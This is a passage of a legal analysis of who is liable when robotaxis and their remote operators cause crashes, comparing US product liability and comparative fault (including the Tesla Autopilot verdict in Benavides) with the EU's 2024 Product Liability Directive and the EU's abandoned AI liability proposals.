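The Chamber, a business lobby supporting Tesla, argues that no car on sale in 2019 would have prevented such reckless driving and that ordinary buyers did not expect the missing features. It says automatic braking for objects outside the lane would have caused false alarms and rear-end collisions. It also warns that a company could pay more if it adds one safety feature than if it adds none. The claimants have a strong reply on the first feature. Cadillac's comparable system already worked only on the roads it was designed for, and in 2017 the NTSB had recommended limits of that kind to Tesla and other carmakers. The Chamber's objection is more convincing for braking, because a safer response to one hazard can create another.

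### Predictable mistakes by remote operators

Koopman calls it inescapable that humans will make mistakes, especially when a company puts them in a dangerous situation as remote operators under time pressure. He adds that careful companies can still run such systems safely. The inevitability of mistakes matters in a product claim because a manufacturer must design for mistakes it can foresee.

A robotaxi company may foresee its remote operators' mistakes better than Tesla foresaw McGee's. If Waymo's records showed that agents misread a particular prompt once in every 200 requests, the claimant could use that figure much as Benavides' lawyers used the strikeouts, and the operator's mistake would become part of the evidence against the design.

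The comparison with *Benavides* is limited because McGee was a customer whom the name "Autopilot" might have misled, whereas a remote operator is a trained worker who knows that the software needs help. A manufacturer could also defend against a warning claim by showing that its training had covered the danger, since Florida law requires no warning about a danger the user already knows. That defense would be harder if the prompt contained only a question and the operator did not know that answering "No" would send the car forward.

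### Dividing the loss

Under comparative fault, a jury assigns each responsible party a percentage of the fault, and most states apply this to product claims as well as negligence. Suppose a cyclist loses $1 million in a collision with a robotaxi. The jury assigns 10% to the cyclist for riding without lights, 50% to a remote operator for a careless answer and 40% to the manufacturer for a confusing prompt. How much the manufacturer owes depends on who employs the operator and on whether the state has kept joint and several liability.

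| State rule | Manufacturer owes if a vendor is the operator's only employer | Manufacturer owes if it employs the operator |
|---|---|---|
| Each defendant owes only its own share | $400,000 | $900,000 |
| Joint and several liability | $900,000, with a claim against the vendor for $500,000 | $900,000 |

If a vendor employs the operators, a manufacturer in a state without joint and several liability saves $10,000 on a $1 million award for every percentage point of fault it shifts from the prompt to the operator. The vendor does not have to be a party to the case. In *Benavides*, the jury assigned 67% of the fault to the driver, McGee, who had already settled and was not a defendant. Arizona also allows juries to assign fault to people who are not parties.

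The victim's own share of the fault can determine whether they receive any compensation. Marquette Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) notes that most people who die in Autopilot crashes are the drivers. If McGee had been the one suing, his 67% share of the fault would have left him with nothing in most states and a third of his damages in California. A passenger or pedestrian injured by a robotaxi will usually have little or no share of the fault, so a product claim is worth more to them than to a Tesla driver.

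When a jury assigns a defendant only a small share of the fault, a successful claim against that defendant can yield little money. In a case about a fatal Tesla crash in 2018, a jury set the damages at $10.5 million but found Tesla only 1% responsible, according to WUSF's *Federal appeals court sides with Tesla in deadly 2018 crash* (2025). Tesla therefore owed $105,000.

### Is a robotaxi ride a product?

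Strict product liability traditionally applies to companies that sell products. It applies easily to software in a car somebody has bought, as in *Benavides*. A robotaxi company keeps its cars and sells rides, which courts usually treat as services. In *Ferrari v. Grand Canyon Dories* (1995), a California appeals court held that a river-rafting company was not strictly liable for its raft because it was selling a trip. A robotaxi passenger could answer that the robotaxi company, unlike the rafting company, developed the technology that makes its vehicle work. California's Supreme Court has extended strict liability to companies that lease products, so a claim does not necessarily require a sale.

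Software by itself is harder to classify. Software as a service has typically been less exposed to liability than products (McCarty, 2026, *New legislation would apply product liability principles to AI*). In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two mushroom hunters needed liver transplants after relying on an encyclopedia. A federal appeals court held that the ideas in a book were not a product, but it accepted that aeronautical charts could be, since pilots use them much as they use a compass, and suggested that software might be too. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida let product claims go forward against the maker of the chatbot app Character.AI so far as they concerned the app's design. Software that steers a car is much more like the charts than the encyclopedia.

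The operator's advice is almost certainly a service. Someone harmed because an operator misread a clear picture on a well-designed screen therefore has a negligence claim but no product liability claim. A vendor that supplies only operators is also unlikely to be a defendant in a product liability case. If the vendor also wrote the operators' screen software, a claimant might sue it over the screen's design.

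American claimants can also sue a manufacturer or fleet company for negligent design, so these distinctions matter less than they seem to. A negligence claim requires showing that the company acted unreasonably, but a risk-utility claim already requires something close to that.

### Updates after the sale

Product law developed around goods that stay roughly as they were when they left the factory. Under a Florida statute that the Chamber cites, a jury must judge a design by the scientific and technical knowledge available when the product was manufactured, not when the injury occurred. That rule is simple to apply to a 2019 sedan's brakes, but much less clear for a robotaxi built in 2024 that received new control software last week. The sensible reading treats each update as a new release, so that the jury judges the software by what its maker knew when it sent out the version in use during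 the crash. Otherwise a company could defend this month's software by pointing to what was known two years ago.

A manufacturer that leaves old software in place has a weaker duty. Under the Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability (1998), a seller must warn about a danger it discovers after the sale if a reasonable seller would, but it generally has no duty to recall or repair the product unless the government requires it. If it chooses to recall the product, it must do so with reasonable care. That rule could matter to anyone hurt after Waymo's school-bus recall, since NHTSA is now investigating whether the update worked. Waymo also owns its cars and can ground them, so a claimant could argue that Waymo was careless to keep them on the road.

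The federal rules of evidence bar claimants from using a repair made after an accident, such as an update, to prove that a product was defective, so that companies are not discouraged from making repairs. Claimants may use the repair to prove that a fix was possible, or who controlled the product, if the company disputes either point. California's state courts let claimants use later repairs more freely in strict liability cases.

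### What it costs to prove a defect

Florida claimants need expert testimony to prove a design defect. The Benavides family sued in April 2021 and got its verdict in August 2025. Before the verdict, Tesla tried to exclude three of the claimants' experts, and the judge limited what some of them could say. One of the experts, Mary Cummings, could not tell whether Autopilot had suppressed the emergency brakes or the brakes had failed, because the systems were so entangled. Losing an expert can end a claim. In the 2018 crash case, a judge excluded the opinion of the claimant's battery expert and then dismissed the claim about the battery's fire protection.

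Getting the data can also be expensive. According to Electrek, Tesla denied that certain crash data in *Benavides* existed, but an outside researcher recovered it, and in October 2025 the judge sanctioned Tesla for "willful" and "deliberate" violations. Few people with a moderate injury could pay for that kind of data recovery.

Casey's inference approach would avoid some of this expense, because the claimant would not have to find the faulty line of code. Florida has a similar rule, which lets a jury infer a defect when a product malfunctions during normal use. Rabb (2026), in *Product-Defect Presumption Lives On*, reports that an appeals court there upheld a $103 million award against Ford over a modified Mustang that exploded. This kind of inference is less useful against a hybrid system, because the manufacturer can point to the operator as another possible cause. The inference becomes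 much stronger if the logs show that nobody was connected to the car.

### The wrong tool?

Koopman calls product liability "simply the wrong tool for the job" when a computer drives badly. Someone hit by a careless human driver needs to prove only that the driver broke a rule of the road, and Koopman thinks people injured by a robotaxi should have an equally workable system. He proposes that a "computer driver" have the same duty of care as a human driver. He is right about a case like a broken arm caused by a robotaxi running a red light. Under product liability, the claimant would spend more on engineers than the claim is worth, even though any witness could tell the jury that the car ran the light.

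Product liability does cover decisions that can't be judged by comparison with a careful driver. Koopman himself asks what happens if the software fails to request help when it should, or cannot stay safe while it waits. Those are questions about design, as are the wording of prompts and the speed limit on remote driving. A claimant can also challenge the design when every human acted reasonably, as with the blurred picture. A large verdict about a design can lead to changes in every car in a fleet, while one about an operator's answer may change only that operator's training.

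American claimants routinely plead negligence, vicarious liability and product liability together, and keep whichever claims the logs support. Claimants have a problem when product liability, the expensive claim, is the only one left. This can happen when the software alone made the mistake and the state doesn't recognize a computer as a driver.

### Proposals to make AI a product by statute

The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would settle the question of classification by making any AI system a "covered product", including one built into hardware. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Section by Section AI LEAD Act* defines a developer as someone who "designs, codes, produces, owns, or substantially modifies" such a system, for their own use or for somebody else's. A company that builds robotaxis would therefore be a developer even if it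 sold only rides and never the vehicles.

According to PolicySoup's *S. 2937 (119th) Bill Overview*, the bill would make developers liable for defective design, inadequate warnings, broken express warranties and unreasonably dangerous products. A deployer, meaning a business that uses the system, would be liable if it substantially modified or intentionally misused the system. A remote operator's careless answer is neither, so a claim against a vendor would still depend on negligence and the lent-worker cases.

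The bill would override state law only where the two conflict, according to Leake Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*. The National Law Review notes that it would apply to any suit filed after enactment, even if the harm happened earlier, and expects objections that this is unfair to defendants. The bill was still in committee in June 2026.

Other federal proposals would do less for someone hurt by a robotaxi. *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) describes a bill by Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy that would make the developers and operators of AI agents liable for hacking. A House Democrat has drafted a bill to make it easier to sue AI developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that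 Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies but override state AI laws. How much that draft would help injured people would depend on whether the override also covered ordinary injury suits.

States are moving in both directions. A Florida bill to limit the liability of companies that make driver-assistance systems died in committee in March 2026, though its sponsor could reintroduce it. In California, a statute that took effect on January 1, 2026 stops anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from defending a lawsuit by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. A robotaxi company sued there can still argue that its software was not defective, or that most of the fault lies with the cyclist or the vendor's operator.

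## How does the EU Product Liability Directive treat remote operation?

A robotaxi company in the EU cannot avoid product liability by selling rides instead of cars, because a business that builds a machine for its own use counts as its manufacturer, and software is a product however the customer gets it. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) contains both rules and replaces a directive from 1985. It covers products that companies first sell or use in the EU from December 9, 2026. A correction moved the start date up from December 10, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a law firm's briefing.

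The EU Product Liability Directive requires member states' laws to make manufacturers liable for injuries caused by defective products, even without proof of carelessness. It has one test for defects, while American law has three. A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that the public at large is entitled to expect or that the law requires. If a remote operator's mistake causes an injury, a court first has to decide whether the operator's work is part of the product.

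### Components, related services and control

The Directive's treatment of remote operation depends on three linked definitions. A component is anything, physical or not, that someone has built into a product or connected to it. A robotaxi's cameras and control software are both components. If a defective component added under the manufacturer's control makes the whole car unsafe, the manufacturer is liable.

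Components include related services. A related service is a digital service so closely tied to a product that the product could not perform at least one of its functions without it. Examples in the recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before the binding articles, include live traffic data in a navigation system and a service that monitors and regulates a smart fridge's temperature.

Under the Directive, "manufacturer's control" concerns a product and its components, and has little to do with supervising workers. A manufacturer controls a component if it connects the component to its product or authorizes someone else to do so. Making the connection technically possible or recommending a brand of component is not enough. A manufacturer also keeps control of the product itself for as long as it can send software updates.

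Wagner (2024), in *Next Generation EU Product Liability*, sums up the principle as "liability follows control". Wagner reasons that a self-driving car turns its driver into a passenger, so responsibility should move to the company that decides how the car behaves.

This kind of control is much easier to prove than the right to control a worker. If Waymo ran cars in the EU as it does in the United States, it would have authorized its vendors' operators to connect to them. It would not matter who paid the operators or gave them orders. But this helps a victim only if the operators' work counts as a component.

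### Is a control center a related service?

Suppose an operator with a clear picture on a well-designed screen wrongly tells a car that the lane is empty, and the car hits a cyclist. If the control center is a related service, the cyclist can argue that the wrong answer was a defect in a component, for which the manufacturer is strictly liable. If it is an ordinary human service, the wrong answer alone does not give the cyclist a product claim, and the cyclist has to rely on national law about careless workers and their employers.

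The functional part of the definition fits a control center well. A car that needs an operator to get around an unusual roadblock loses that ability when nobody answers. Legislators included related services to cover those that affect a product's safety as much as its physical parts do, and an operator who tells a car whether to go has that effect.

Some commentary supports a broad reading of the Directive. The European Law Institute is an independent body that works on European law reform. Its *Liability for Defective Software Under the New EU Product Liability Regime* (2026) concludes, in discussing components, that "even genuine services" are covered if they meet the definition of a related service. The law firm Freshfields' *Product Risks Today* (2025) describes the change as effectively expanding liability to providers of digital services.

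The word "digital" is the main obstacle to treating remote operation as a related service. In its *Non-paper on digital elements of the proposal for a new PLD* (2023), the European Commission told national governments that a related service "must be a digital service" and that services by themselves stayed outside the rules. Its examples, including cloud backup and a continuous supply of training data, run mostly on computers. The cyclist could reply that an operator's answer also reaches the car as data, but a doctor who checks a patient's heart monitor from home works over a network too, and few people would call the doctor part of the monitor.

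The concept of a defect is a poor fit for human judgment. Wagner regards it as a fundamental question whether the concept can work for services at all. Control software tends to repeat a mistake when the same conditions recur, whereas one tired operator's misreading is little evidence of how the next operator will perform. A company could also cite *Krone* (2021), in which the Court of Justice of the EU held that harmful health advice did not make a newspaper a defective product. It would argue that an operator's "No" is likewise just information. This argument is weaker, because the Directive's example of traffic data shows that information can be part of a related service when a product depends on it.

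No court has ruled on how the new directive treats remote operation, since it does not cover products that reached the market before December 9, 2026. Only the Court of Justice can settle the question for the whole EU.

Whether the Directive is best read as covering remote operation may depend on what went wrong. If the center loses requests or has nobody on shift to answer them, the service as a whole has failed, much like a service that stops regulating a fridge's temperature. An operator misreading a single image is closer to an ordinary human mistake, and a court that gave the word "digital" its natural meaning would probably leave it to national law. Remote driving is harder to classify because the operator replaces the control software, which ties the service very closely to the car, but a person then does almost everything that matters.

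### The software around the operator

A victim can often avoid this argument. Software chooses the operator, shows the picture, displays the question and sends back the answer, and a fault in any of these programs can make the car defective. A confusing prompt or a video program that freezes would count as such a fault, however a court viewed the operator.

The car's response to bad advice also matters. People are entitled to expect that a car will not drive past a school bus with flashing lights because a remote operator wrongly answered "No" once. Under the recitals, manufacturers must also allow for foreseeable human behavior, such as a machine user losing concentration, as a remote operator might at the end of a long shift. Warnings cannot make an otherwise defective product safe, so a manufacturer could not protect itself with a warning in the training manual.

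Internet access is not a related service, because manufacturers do not control it, but a product that becomes dangerous when it loses its connection can still be defective. The European Commission gave the example of a driverless car that loses its 5G signal and veers off the road instead of coming to a safe stop.

### Who can be sued

| Party | Position under the Directive |
|---|---|
| Company that builds the machine, even for its own fleet | Liable if the machine is defective, including because of a component under its control |
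| Developer of the control software | Liable if its software made the machine defective |
| Fleet company that bought the machines | Usually not liable, unless it substantially modified them or presents itself as their maker |
| Vendor that supplies remote operators | Liable only if its work is a related service and is defective |
| Individual remote operator | Not liable, though national law on carelessness still applies |

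Two hospital cases under the 1985 directive illustrate the difference between a company that builds its own fleet and one that buys it. In *Veedfald* (2001), a hospital had made a defective fluid, and another hospital under the same public authority used it in treating a patient. The Court of Justice held that product liability could apply even though nobody had sold the fluid. In a 2011 case, a French hospital that had bought a defective heated mattress and used it during surgery was not liable as a manufacturer. The European Law Institute applies the same distinction to driverless taxis. If a manufacturer sells cars to a fleet company, the manufacturer has supplied a product and the fleet company provides a service.

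If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the victim can also sue the importer or the manufacturer's authorized representative in the EU. An American company that brings over its own robotaxis and never sells them may have no importer, because the Directive defines an importer as a business that places foreign goods on the EU market. The victim would then have to sue the representative or pursue the company abroad.

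### Getting the records and proving the defect

The claimant must prove the defect, the harm and the causal link between them. In many European countries, claimants have had few ways to obtain a company's internal documents. Under Article 9, a claimant who presents enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible can have the court order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. The court must limit the order to what is necessary and proportionate, and can protect trade secrets. It can also require the company to present the evidence in an understandable form, which would help a claimant who receives gigabytes of raw sensor data.

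The right to disclosure covers evidence at the defendant's disposal, and national law governs disclosure by anyone else. If a vendor keeps the recordings of its operators' screens and the claimant has sued only the manufacturer, the claimant may be unable to obtain those recordings unless the manufacturer can demand them under its contract.

A court must presume a defect in three situations:

1. The defendant fails to disclose evidence it had to disclose.
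2. The product breaks a mandatory safety rule that is meant to prevent the kind of harm that happened.
3. An obvious malfunction caused the harm during foreseeable use or in ordinary circumstances.

The second presumption also covers a product that lacks recording equipment the law requires. German law requires driverless cars to record their technical supervisors' approvals, so a car that could not record them might be presumed defective without any evidence about how it drove.

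Once the claimant has established a defect, the court presumes that it caused the harm if the harm is of a kind that typically follows from that defect. When technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court also presumes a defect, or its role in the accident, if the claimant shows that it is likely. The recitals mention machine learning as a source of such difficulty and add that the claimant need not explain how the AI system works.

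The defendant can rebut all of these presumptions. If a car drives into a barricade in daylight, the crash looks like an obvious malfunction, but the manufacturer might prove that a remote operator was steering and that the car followed the operator's commands exactly. That proof would give the claimant most of the evidence for a negligence case against the operator and the operator's employer, which may be the manufacturer itself.

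### The manufacturer's defenses

A manufacturer can normally avoid liability by showing that the defect probably arose after the product went on sale. It cannot do so if the defect comes from software, a related service, a substantial modification or a missing safety update under its control. A robotaxi company therefore could not avoid liability by showing that its car became dangerous only after a software update.

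A manufacturer may also defend itself by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect given the state of scientific and technical knowledge. In its explanation of the proposal, the European Commission said this defense should not protect a manufacturer that could still have found and fixed the problem while it controlled the product. That is stricter than the Florida statute, under which only knowledge at the date of manufacture counts.

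A vendor whose work counted as a related service could use the defense for component makers, who are not liable if the defect comes from the larger product's design or from instructions given by that product's manufacturer. This defense could apply if the vendor's operators had followed the robotaxi company's training.

A product is not defective just because a better one exists. A claimant who pointed out that a competitor limits remote driving to a lower speed would still have to show that the public is entitled to expect such a limit.

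Cars already in use can come under the new rules if someone substantially modifies them after the start date, according to Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). Where product safety rules set no other threshold, a modification is substantial if it changes the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way the first risk assessment did not foresee, and increases or changes the danger. An update that let remote staff steer a car that previously only took their advice would probably be substantial, unless the manufacturer had planned for it. A new ten-year period for bringing claims would then begin.

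### A defect combined with an operator's mistake

Under Article 13, a third party's act or omission that contributes to the harm does not reduce the manufacturer's liability. The recitals give the example of a hacker who exploits a weakness in a product. The manufacturer must still compensate the victim in full, and can then try to recover part of the money from the hacker.

Under the Directive, a manufacturer whose defective product contributes to a crash owes the victim full compensation even if a remote operator was also at fault. Suppose a cyclist loses €1 million in a crash caused by a confusing prompt and by an operator who answered it without looking properly. A court finds the operator, who works for a vendor, 70% to blame. The manufacturer still owes the cyclist the whole €1 million, but can seek €700,000 from the vendor under national law. If the vendor is insolvent, the manufacturer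 bears that loss. In an American state where each defendant owes only its own share, the cyclist might collect only $300,000 of a $1 million loss from the manufacturer.

If the operator works for the manufacturer, the company can hardly call its employee a third party. The product claim is still useful to a victim in Germany, because the manufacturer can't defeat it by proving that it chose and supervised the employee with care.

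The victim's own fault can reduce the award. If a household robot burns its owner's hand while the owner is piloting it from a phone, a court may reduce or refuse compensation even if the robot was defective. If the robot burns a visitor, the manufacturer owes the visitor full compensation because the owner is a third party.

Liability under the Directive requires a defect that helped cause the harm. If the car was carefully designed and working but the operator was careless, the manufacturer is not liable under the Directive unless the operator's work is itself a component. The European Law Institute warns that causation may be hard to prove when software only prompted a human to make the harmful decision, and it notes that national law governs some of these disputes. A manufacturer facing a claim about a badly worded prompt would argue that the operator's decision caused the harm. The claimant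 could answer that the prompt existed to produce a decision the car would act on.

### Losses and defendants outside the Directive

Only natural persons can claim compensation, which covers death, physical injury, medically recognized psychological harm and property damage. Victims no longer have to bear the first €500 of property damage. National law determines whether they can recover for pain and suffering.

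The Directive does not cover damage to the defective product itself or to property used only for professional purposes. If a delivery robot knocks over a cyclist, the bicycle and a laptop that the cyclist uses both at home and at work are covered. The files on that laptop are not, because the Directive excludes data used even partly for work. If the robot also dents a self-employed courier's van, and the courier uses the van only for work, national law governs the claim for the repair. Wagner criticizes this exclusion because it leaves two systems of liability side by side. The Directive also excludes purely financial losses, discrimination and breaches of privacy unless they accompany harm that it covers.

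The Directive also does not cover a fleet operator that merely uses its machines badly. A company that buys sound robotaxis and puts exhausted operators in charge of them has not made a defective product. Victims can still bring fault claims under national law, and rules such as Germany's strict liability for vehicle keepers still apply. The Commission proposed a separate directive to help victims prove fault in cases involving AI, but withdrew it.

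The German keeper's strict liability is capped, but member states may not cap claims under the Directive. If a defective driverless bus injured dozens of people, those whose losses exceeded the keeper's limit could claim the rest from the manufacturer.

### Which countries have adopted the rules

Member states must transpose the directive into national law by December 9, 2026, but many were behind schedule. Less than four months before the deadline, Reed Smith found that only Hungary, Lithuania and Croatia had finished. Twelve countries had draft laws, with Germany, Slovakia and the Netherlands the furthest along. Seven more were at an early stage, and five, including Spain and Portugal, had shown no public progress. In Austria, consultation on a draft closed on November 12, and *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026) reported on December 4 that the government had still not sent a bill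 to parliament.

Victims can be worse off if a country adopts the directive's rules late, because an injured person generally cannot enforce a directive against a private company. That country's courts must apply the old national law, interpreting it in line with the new rules as far as its wording allows. Northern Ireland must also adopt the rules by the deadline, according to CMS's *Transposition Time Updates*, while the rest of the United Kingdom keeps its own 1987 statute.

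The German government's bill is Bundestag paper 21/4297 of February 25, 2026, according to a lecture by Kaufmann. In August it was still in parliament and was expected to be adopted in the fall. It keeps the defense for defects that nobody could have discovered, except for genetically engineered products. The older German act capped a manufacturer's liability for deaths and injuries from the same defect at €85 million, a cap the Directive no longer allows.

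Member states may make their rules stricter or looser than the Directive only where it permits, so Germany cannot decide for itself whether a control center is a related service. National rules are still starting to differ. Finland will keep denying manufacturers the defense for undiscoverable defects. Finland and Sweden have also proposed less strict wording for the "excessive difficulties" that trigger a presumption, which could make it easier to sue over a complicated machine in those countries. Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive* (2026) warns that such differences may encourage claimants to look for a favorable court.

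## What did the EU's proposals on AI liability offer?

Three EU plans, none of which became law, would have made it easier to claim compensation when the Product Liability Directive doesn't help, for instance because a company operated a sound machine badly. In 2019 an expert group wanted whoever operates a dangerous AI system to pay without proof of fault, and in 2020 the European Parliament asked for legislation along those lines. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a milder plan, under which victims would still have had to prove fault but would have had some help with the evidence.

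### An operator instead of an owner

The Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies proposed in findings 9 to 12 of its report that the "operator" of a risky technology should be strictly liable for the harm it causes. The operator is the person who controls the risk of running the technology and benefits from running it. Separately, the group wanted businesses to answer for software as they do for human helpers.

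The experts considered placing this liability on producers, who can do the most to prevent accidents once faulty software causes most of them. They also saw a case for owners, who choose when and where a machine runs and would pay for a producer's insurance anyway through the price. They eventually replaced "owner", "user" and "keeper" with a more neutral word that could fit any of these parties.

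The rule would apply to technology that operates in non-private places and can typically cause significant harm. The experts had in mind vehicles, drones, and delivery or cleaning robots above a certain weight and speed. They left out most smart home appliances and had doubts about including surgical and industrial robots that stay in one place, since patients usually have contracts and factory workers have compensation schemes. In one of their examples, a factory's transport robot malfunctions, leaves the building and runs into a passerby, who should not have to prove that anyone at the factory was careless.

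The experts treat control as a matter of degree. Someone who merely switches a machine on has some control, because this exposes other people to its risks. Someone who determines the result, for instance by entering a car's destination or setting a robot's next task, has more. But the more autonomous a machine is, the less anyone controls the details of what it does, and a company that keeps updating the software may then affect the risk more than the person who starts the machine.

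The experts distinguished a frontend operator, who primarily decides on the use of the technology and benefits from it, from a backend operator, who continuously defines its features and provides essential support. The owner of a self-driving car is its frontend operator when they take it to the shops. The company that updates the car's maps and software and decides when it needs maintenance is the backend operator. A robotaxi company can be both. If there are two operators, only the one with more control over the risk would be strictly liable. The experts chose not to compare the operators' benefits because benefits are hard to measure.

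### Who has more control when a remote center takes over?

Suppose restaurant chain R leases sidewalk delivery robots from company S, which writes their software and runs a remote center. Several actions affect where a robot goes.

| Action | Who takes it |
|---|---|
| Switching the robot on | R |
| Entering the delivery address | R |
| Answering the robot's question about a blocked sidewalk | S's remote center |
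| Steering the robot around a parked van | S's remote center |
| Changing how the robot crosses roads, through an update | S |

S probably has more control over the risk, so S alone would be strictly liable to a pedestrian the robot knocks down. Entering the address counts as a strong form of control on the experts' scale, but it has little effect on whether the robot hits somebody on the way.

The answer is less clear if a separate vendor, V, runs the remote center. V's employee may be steering at the moment of the collision, but V doesn't define the robot's features, and under the experts' definition a backend operator must do that as well as provide support. V might therefore not be an operator, in which case S would remain liable. If a court counted V as another backend operator, it would have to compare V's control with S's. The experts didn't make clear whether to compare control over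 the whole operation or only at the moment of the accident.

If liability depended only on who had control at the moment of the accident, it would move between S and V with each handover, and the pedestrian would need the logs to find out whom to sue. The experts' advice to legislators suggests that they would not have wanted this. They recommended naming the liable party in advance. For highly automated cars, this could be the provider that runs the system and enters the car in a national register. A handover would then not change whom the victim could sue.

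Two other findings would have helped a victim who could not tell what had happened. Under the first, producers would have to build in logging where appropriate. If the logs were missing, or the victim could not get reasonable access to them, the court would presume whatever the victim had needed the logs to prove, unless the defendant proved otherwise. The experts' second finding covered businesses that cooperate on a "commercial and technological unit". If the victim could prove that some part of the unit caused the harm in a way that makes someone liable, but not which part, all the potentially responsible businesses would be jointly and severally liable. A robot and the remote center it depends on seem to form such a unit.

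### Where to draw the line on risk

Legal scholars have criticized the experts' test for strict liability because it doesn't specify how severe or frequent the harm must be. A company with a new kind of machine might not learn which rule applied to it until a judge decided a case after an accident. There is often little data on how dangerous such a machine is, and an update can make it more or less dangerous.

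It is also unclear why the place where the harm happens should matter. A faulty smart-home system can burn down a house and kill guests who never agreed to the risk. Under the experts' criteria, a pedestrian hit by a delivery robot outside the house would not have to prove fault, but a guest burned by a household robot in the kitchen probably would.

The experts' examples were mostly machines that move by themselves, and scholars pointed out that the experts had not defined how autonomous a machine must be. A machine might be entirely independent, or a person might supervise or steer it from a distance, and a hybrid system can switch between all three within ten minutes. Limiting strict liability to machines that can do serious harm also means people with smaller losses must prove fault, although they have the least reason to spend money on a lawsuit.

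The experts could answer that victims of similar dangers should have similar rights, and that a pedestrian is in at least as much danger from a robot van as from an ordinary van, for which many countries already impose strict liability. They also expected legislators to fill in the details. A list of covered machines would remove most of the uncertainty, but it would not justify treating machines in a kitchen differently from machines on a sidewalk.

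### Parliament's version

The European Parliament cannot normally propose EU legislation itself, but it can ask the Commission to do so. It did this on October 20, 2020, when it adopted the resolution *Civil liability regime for artificial intelligence* by 626 votes to 25, with 40 abstentions. The resolution included a complete draft regulation, which would have applied directly in every member state.

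The draft defined control as "any action of an operator that influences the operation of an AI-system", including determining its input. A remote assistant's answer is an input, so a company could not have argued that its staff only give advice and so have no control. To be a frontend operator, a person needed only "a degree of control" over a risk and some benefit from the system's operation. Vendor V would probably have qualified, even though it writes no software. Read literally, the definition of a frontend operator might also have covered V's individual employees, who influence the robot and get paid for it. A court would probably have decided that only the business benefits from the robot's operation, but the draft had no exception for employees.

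Operators of high-risk systems would have been strictly liable and would have needed insurance. Only force majeure would have excused them; they could not have defended themselves by proving they had been careful or by blaming the system's autonomy.

Parliament left the list of high-risk systems blank for the Commission to fill in, so it is unclear whether delivery robots would have been on it. For unlisted systems, a court would have presumed that the operator was at fault unless the operator proved that it had chosen a suitable system, put it into operation properly, monitored it and installed all updates.

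The draft also had a gap for hybrid systems, because strict liability covered harm from an activity, device or process "driven by" the AI system. A car that changes lanes on a remote assistant's advice clearly fits that wording, but if a remote operator was steering, the company could have argued that a person was driving the activity. The broad definition of control didn't close this gap, because it determined who counted as an operator, not which accidents the rule covered.

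Parliament's biggest change from the Expert Group's plan was to make all operators jointly and severally liable. Suppose a delivery robot injures a pedestrian, whose losses are €600,000, and a court puts S's share of control at 60%, V's at 30% and R's at 10%. The pedestrian could collect the full €600,000 from R. After paying it, R could recover €360,000 from S and €180,000 from V. If V were insolvent, R and S would bear V's share.

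The companies would still have argued over who controlled what, but the pedestrian would already have had the money. However, a restaurant chain with little influence over the robot might have had to pay first and sue later. Compulsory insurance would have made this easier to bear.

Parliament also set low limits on compensation. Operators of high-risk systems would have owed at most €2 million for death or injury, and €1 million for property damage or for serious non-physical harm that caused a verifiable economic loss. All victims of the same event would have shared these amounts in proportion to their losses. If one injured pedestrian lost €3 million and another €1 million, they would have received €1.5 million and €500,000. Parliament set a lower ceiling than in product liability because, it reasoned, a defect can affect a whole product line, while its own rules dealt with a single operation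 of one system.

Parliament's proposed regulation would have overridden national strict liability rules that conflicted with it. Germany's limit for vehicle keepers is higher than the draft's cap, so badly injured people there might have received less. One article of the draft preserved product liability claims, but another gave the regulation priority over the product liability rules when the operator had also produced the system. A robotaxi company that built its own cars would surely have relied on the second article to keep its liability under the cap.

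### The Commission's milder plan

The European Commission received 233 responses to a public consultation before drafting its proposed *AI Liability Directive* (2022). Citizens, consumer organizations and academic institutions strongly supported strict liability with compulsory insurance, while most businesses considered strict liability disproportionate. The proposal left strict liability out, and the Commission would have reconsidered it five years after the deadline for member states to write the directive into national law. One reason for the delay was that AI products able to endanger the general public were not yet widely available. By 2026 Waymo had a large robotaxi fleet, though in the United States.

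The directive would have left each country's definition of fault alone and helped claimants with evidence. A court could have ordered a company to disclose evidence about a high-risk AI system that a claimant plausibly suspected of causing harm. The claimant could have sought this order before suing if the company had already refused a request for the evidence. If a defendant disobeyed the order, the court would have presumed that it had broken the duty of care at issue.

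The claimant would also have had help in linking a person's fault to what the software did. The court would have presumed this link if:

1. the defendant, or somebody for whose behavior it was responsible, had broken a duty of care meant to prevent that kind of harm;
2. the fault had reasonably likely influenced what the AI system did or failed to do; and
3. the system's output, or its failure to produce one, had caused the harm.

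This would have been useful in a case like the school bus incident in Austin, where the car might have driven on even without the operator's wrong answer. If the same thing happened in the EU and the car hit a child, the child's family would have to prove that the operator had been careless and that the car's movement had caused the injury. The company would then have to prove that the operator's answer had made no difference, and it would have the logs to do so.

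The presumption covered an employer whose remote operator was careless. If a vendor employed the operator, the court would first have had to decide under national rules on lent workers whether the robotaxi company was responsible for the operator's behavior.

The right to disclosure might have helped claimants less. Only companies with duties under the EU's AI Act, the 2024 regulation on AI safety, would have had to hand over evidence, and the Act leaves most of its requirements for cars to separate vehicle-safety rules. Courts also could not have applied the presumption to a high-risk system if the claimant could reasonably get the evidence and expertise to prove the causal link. The presumption would not have applied to a private owner who simply switched on a household robot, though it could have applied to one who ignored the instructions about where to use the robot.

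### Advice from a machine and advice to a machine

In recital 15, the Commission explained that the directive need not cover cases in which an AI system only gave information or advice and a person then made a decision and acted on it. For example, a doctor might agree with a program's suggestion and prescribe the wrong drug. The Commission reasoned that the AI does nothing between the person's act and the harm, so causation is no harder to prove than in a case without AI.

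In remote assistance the order is reversed, because the person gives the advice and the software acts on it. The software's output comes between the human mistake and the injury, which is the situation the Commission wrote the presumption for. The recital therefore wouldn't have excluded claims over a remote assistant's bad advice. In other arrangements, whether it excluded a claim would have depended on who carried out the movement.

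| What happened | Would the directive have covered it? |
|---|---|
| A remote operator advised, and the software moved the car | Yes |
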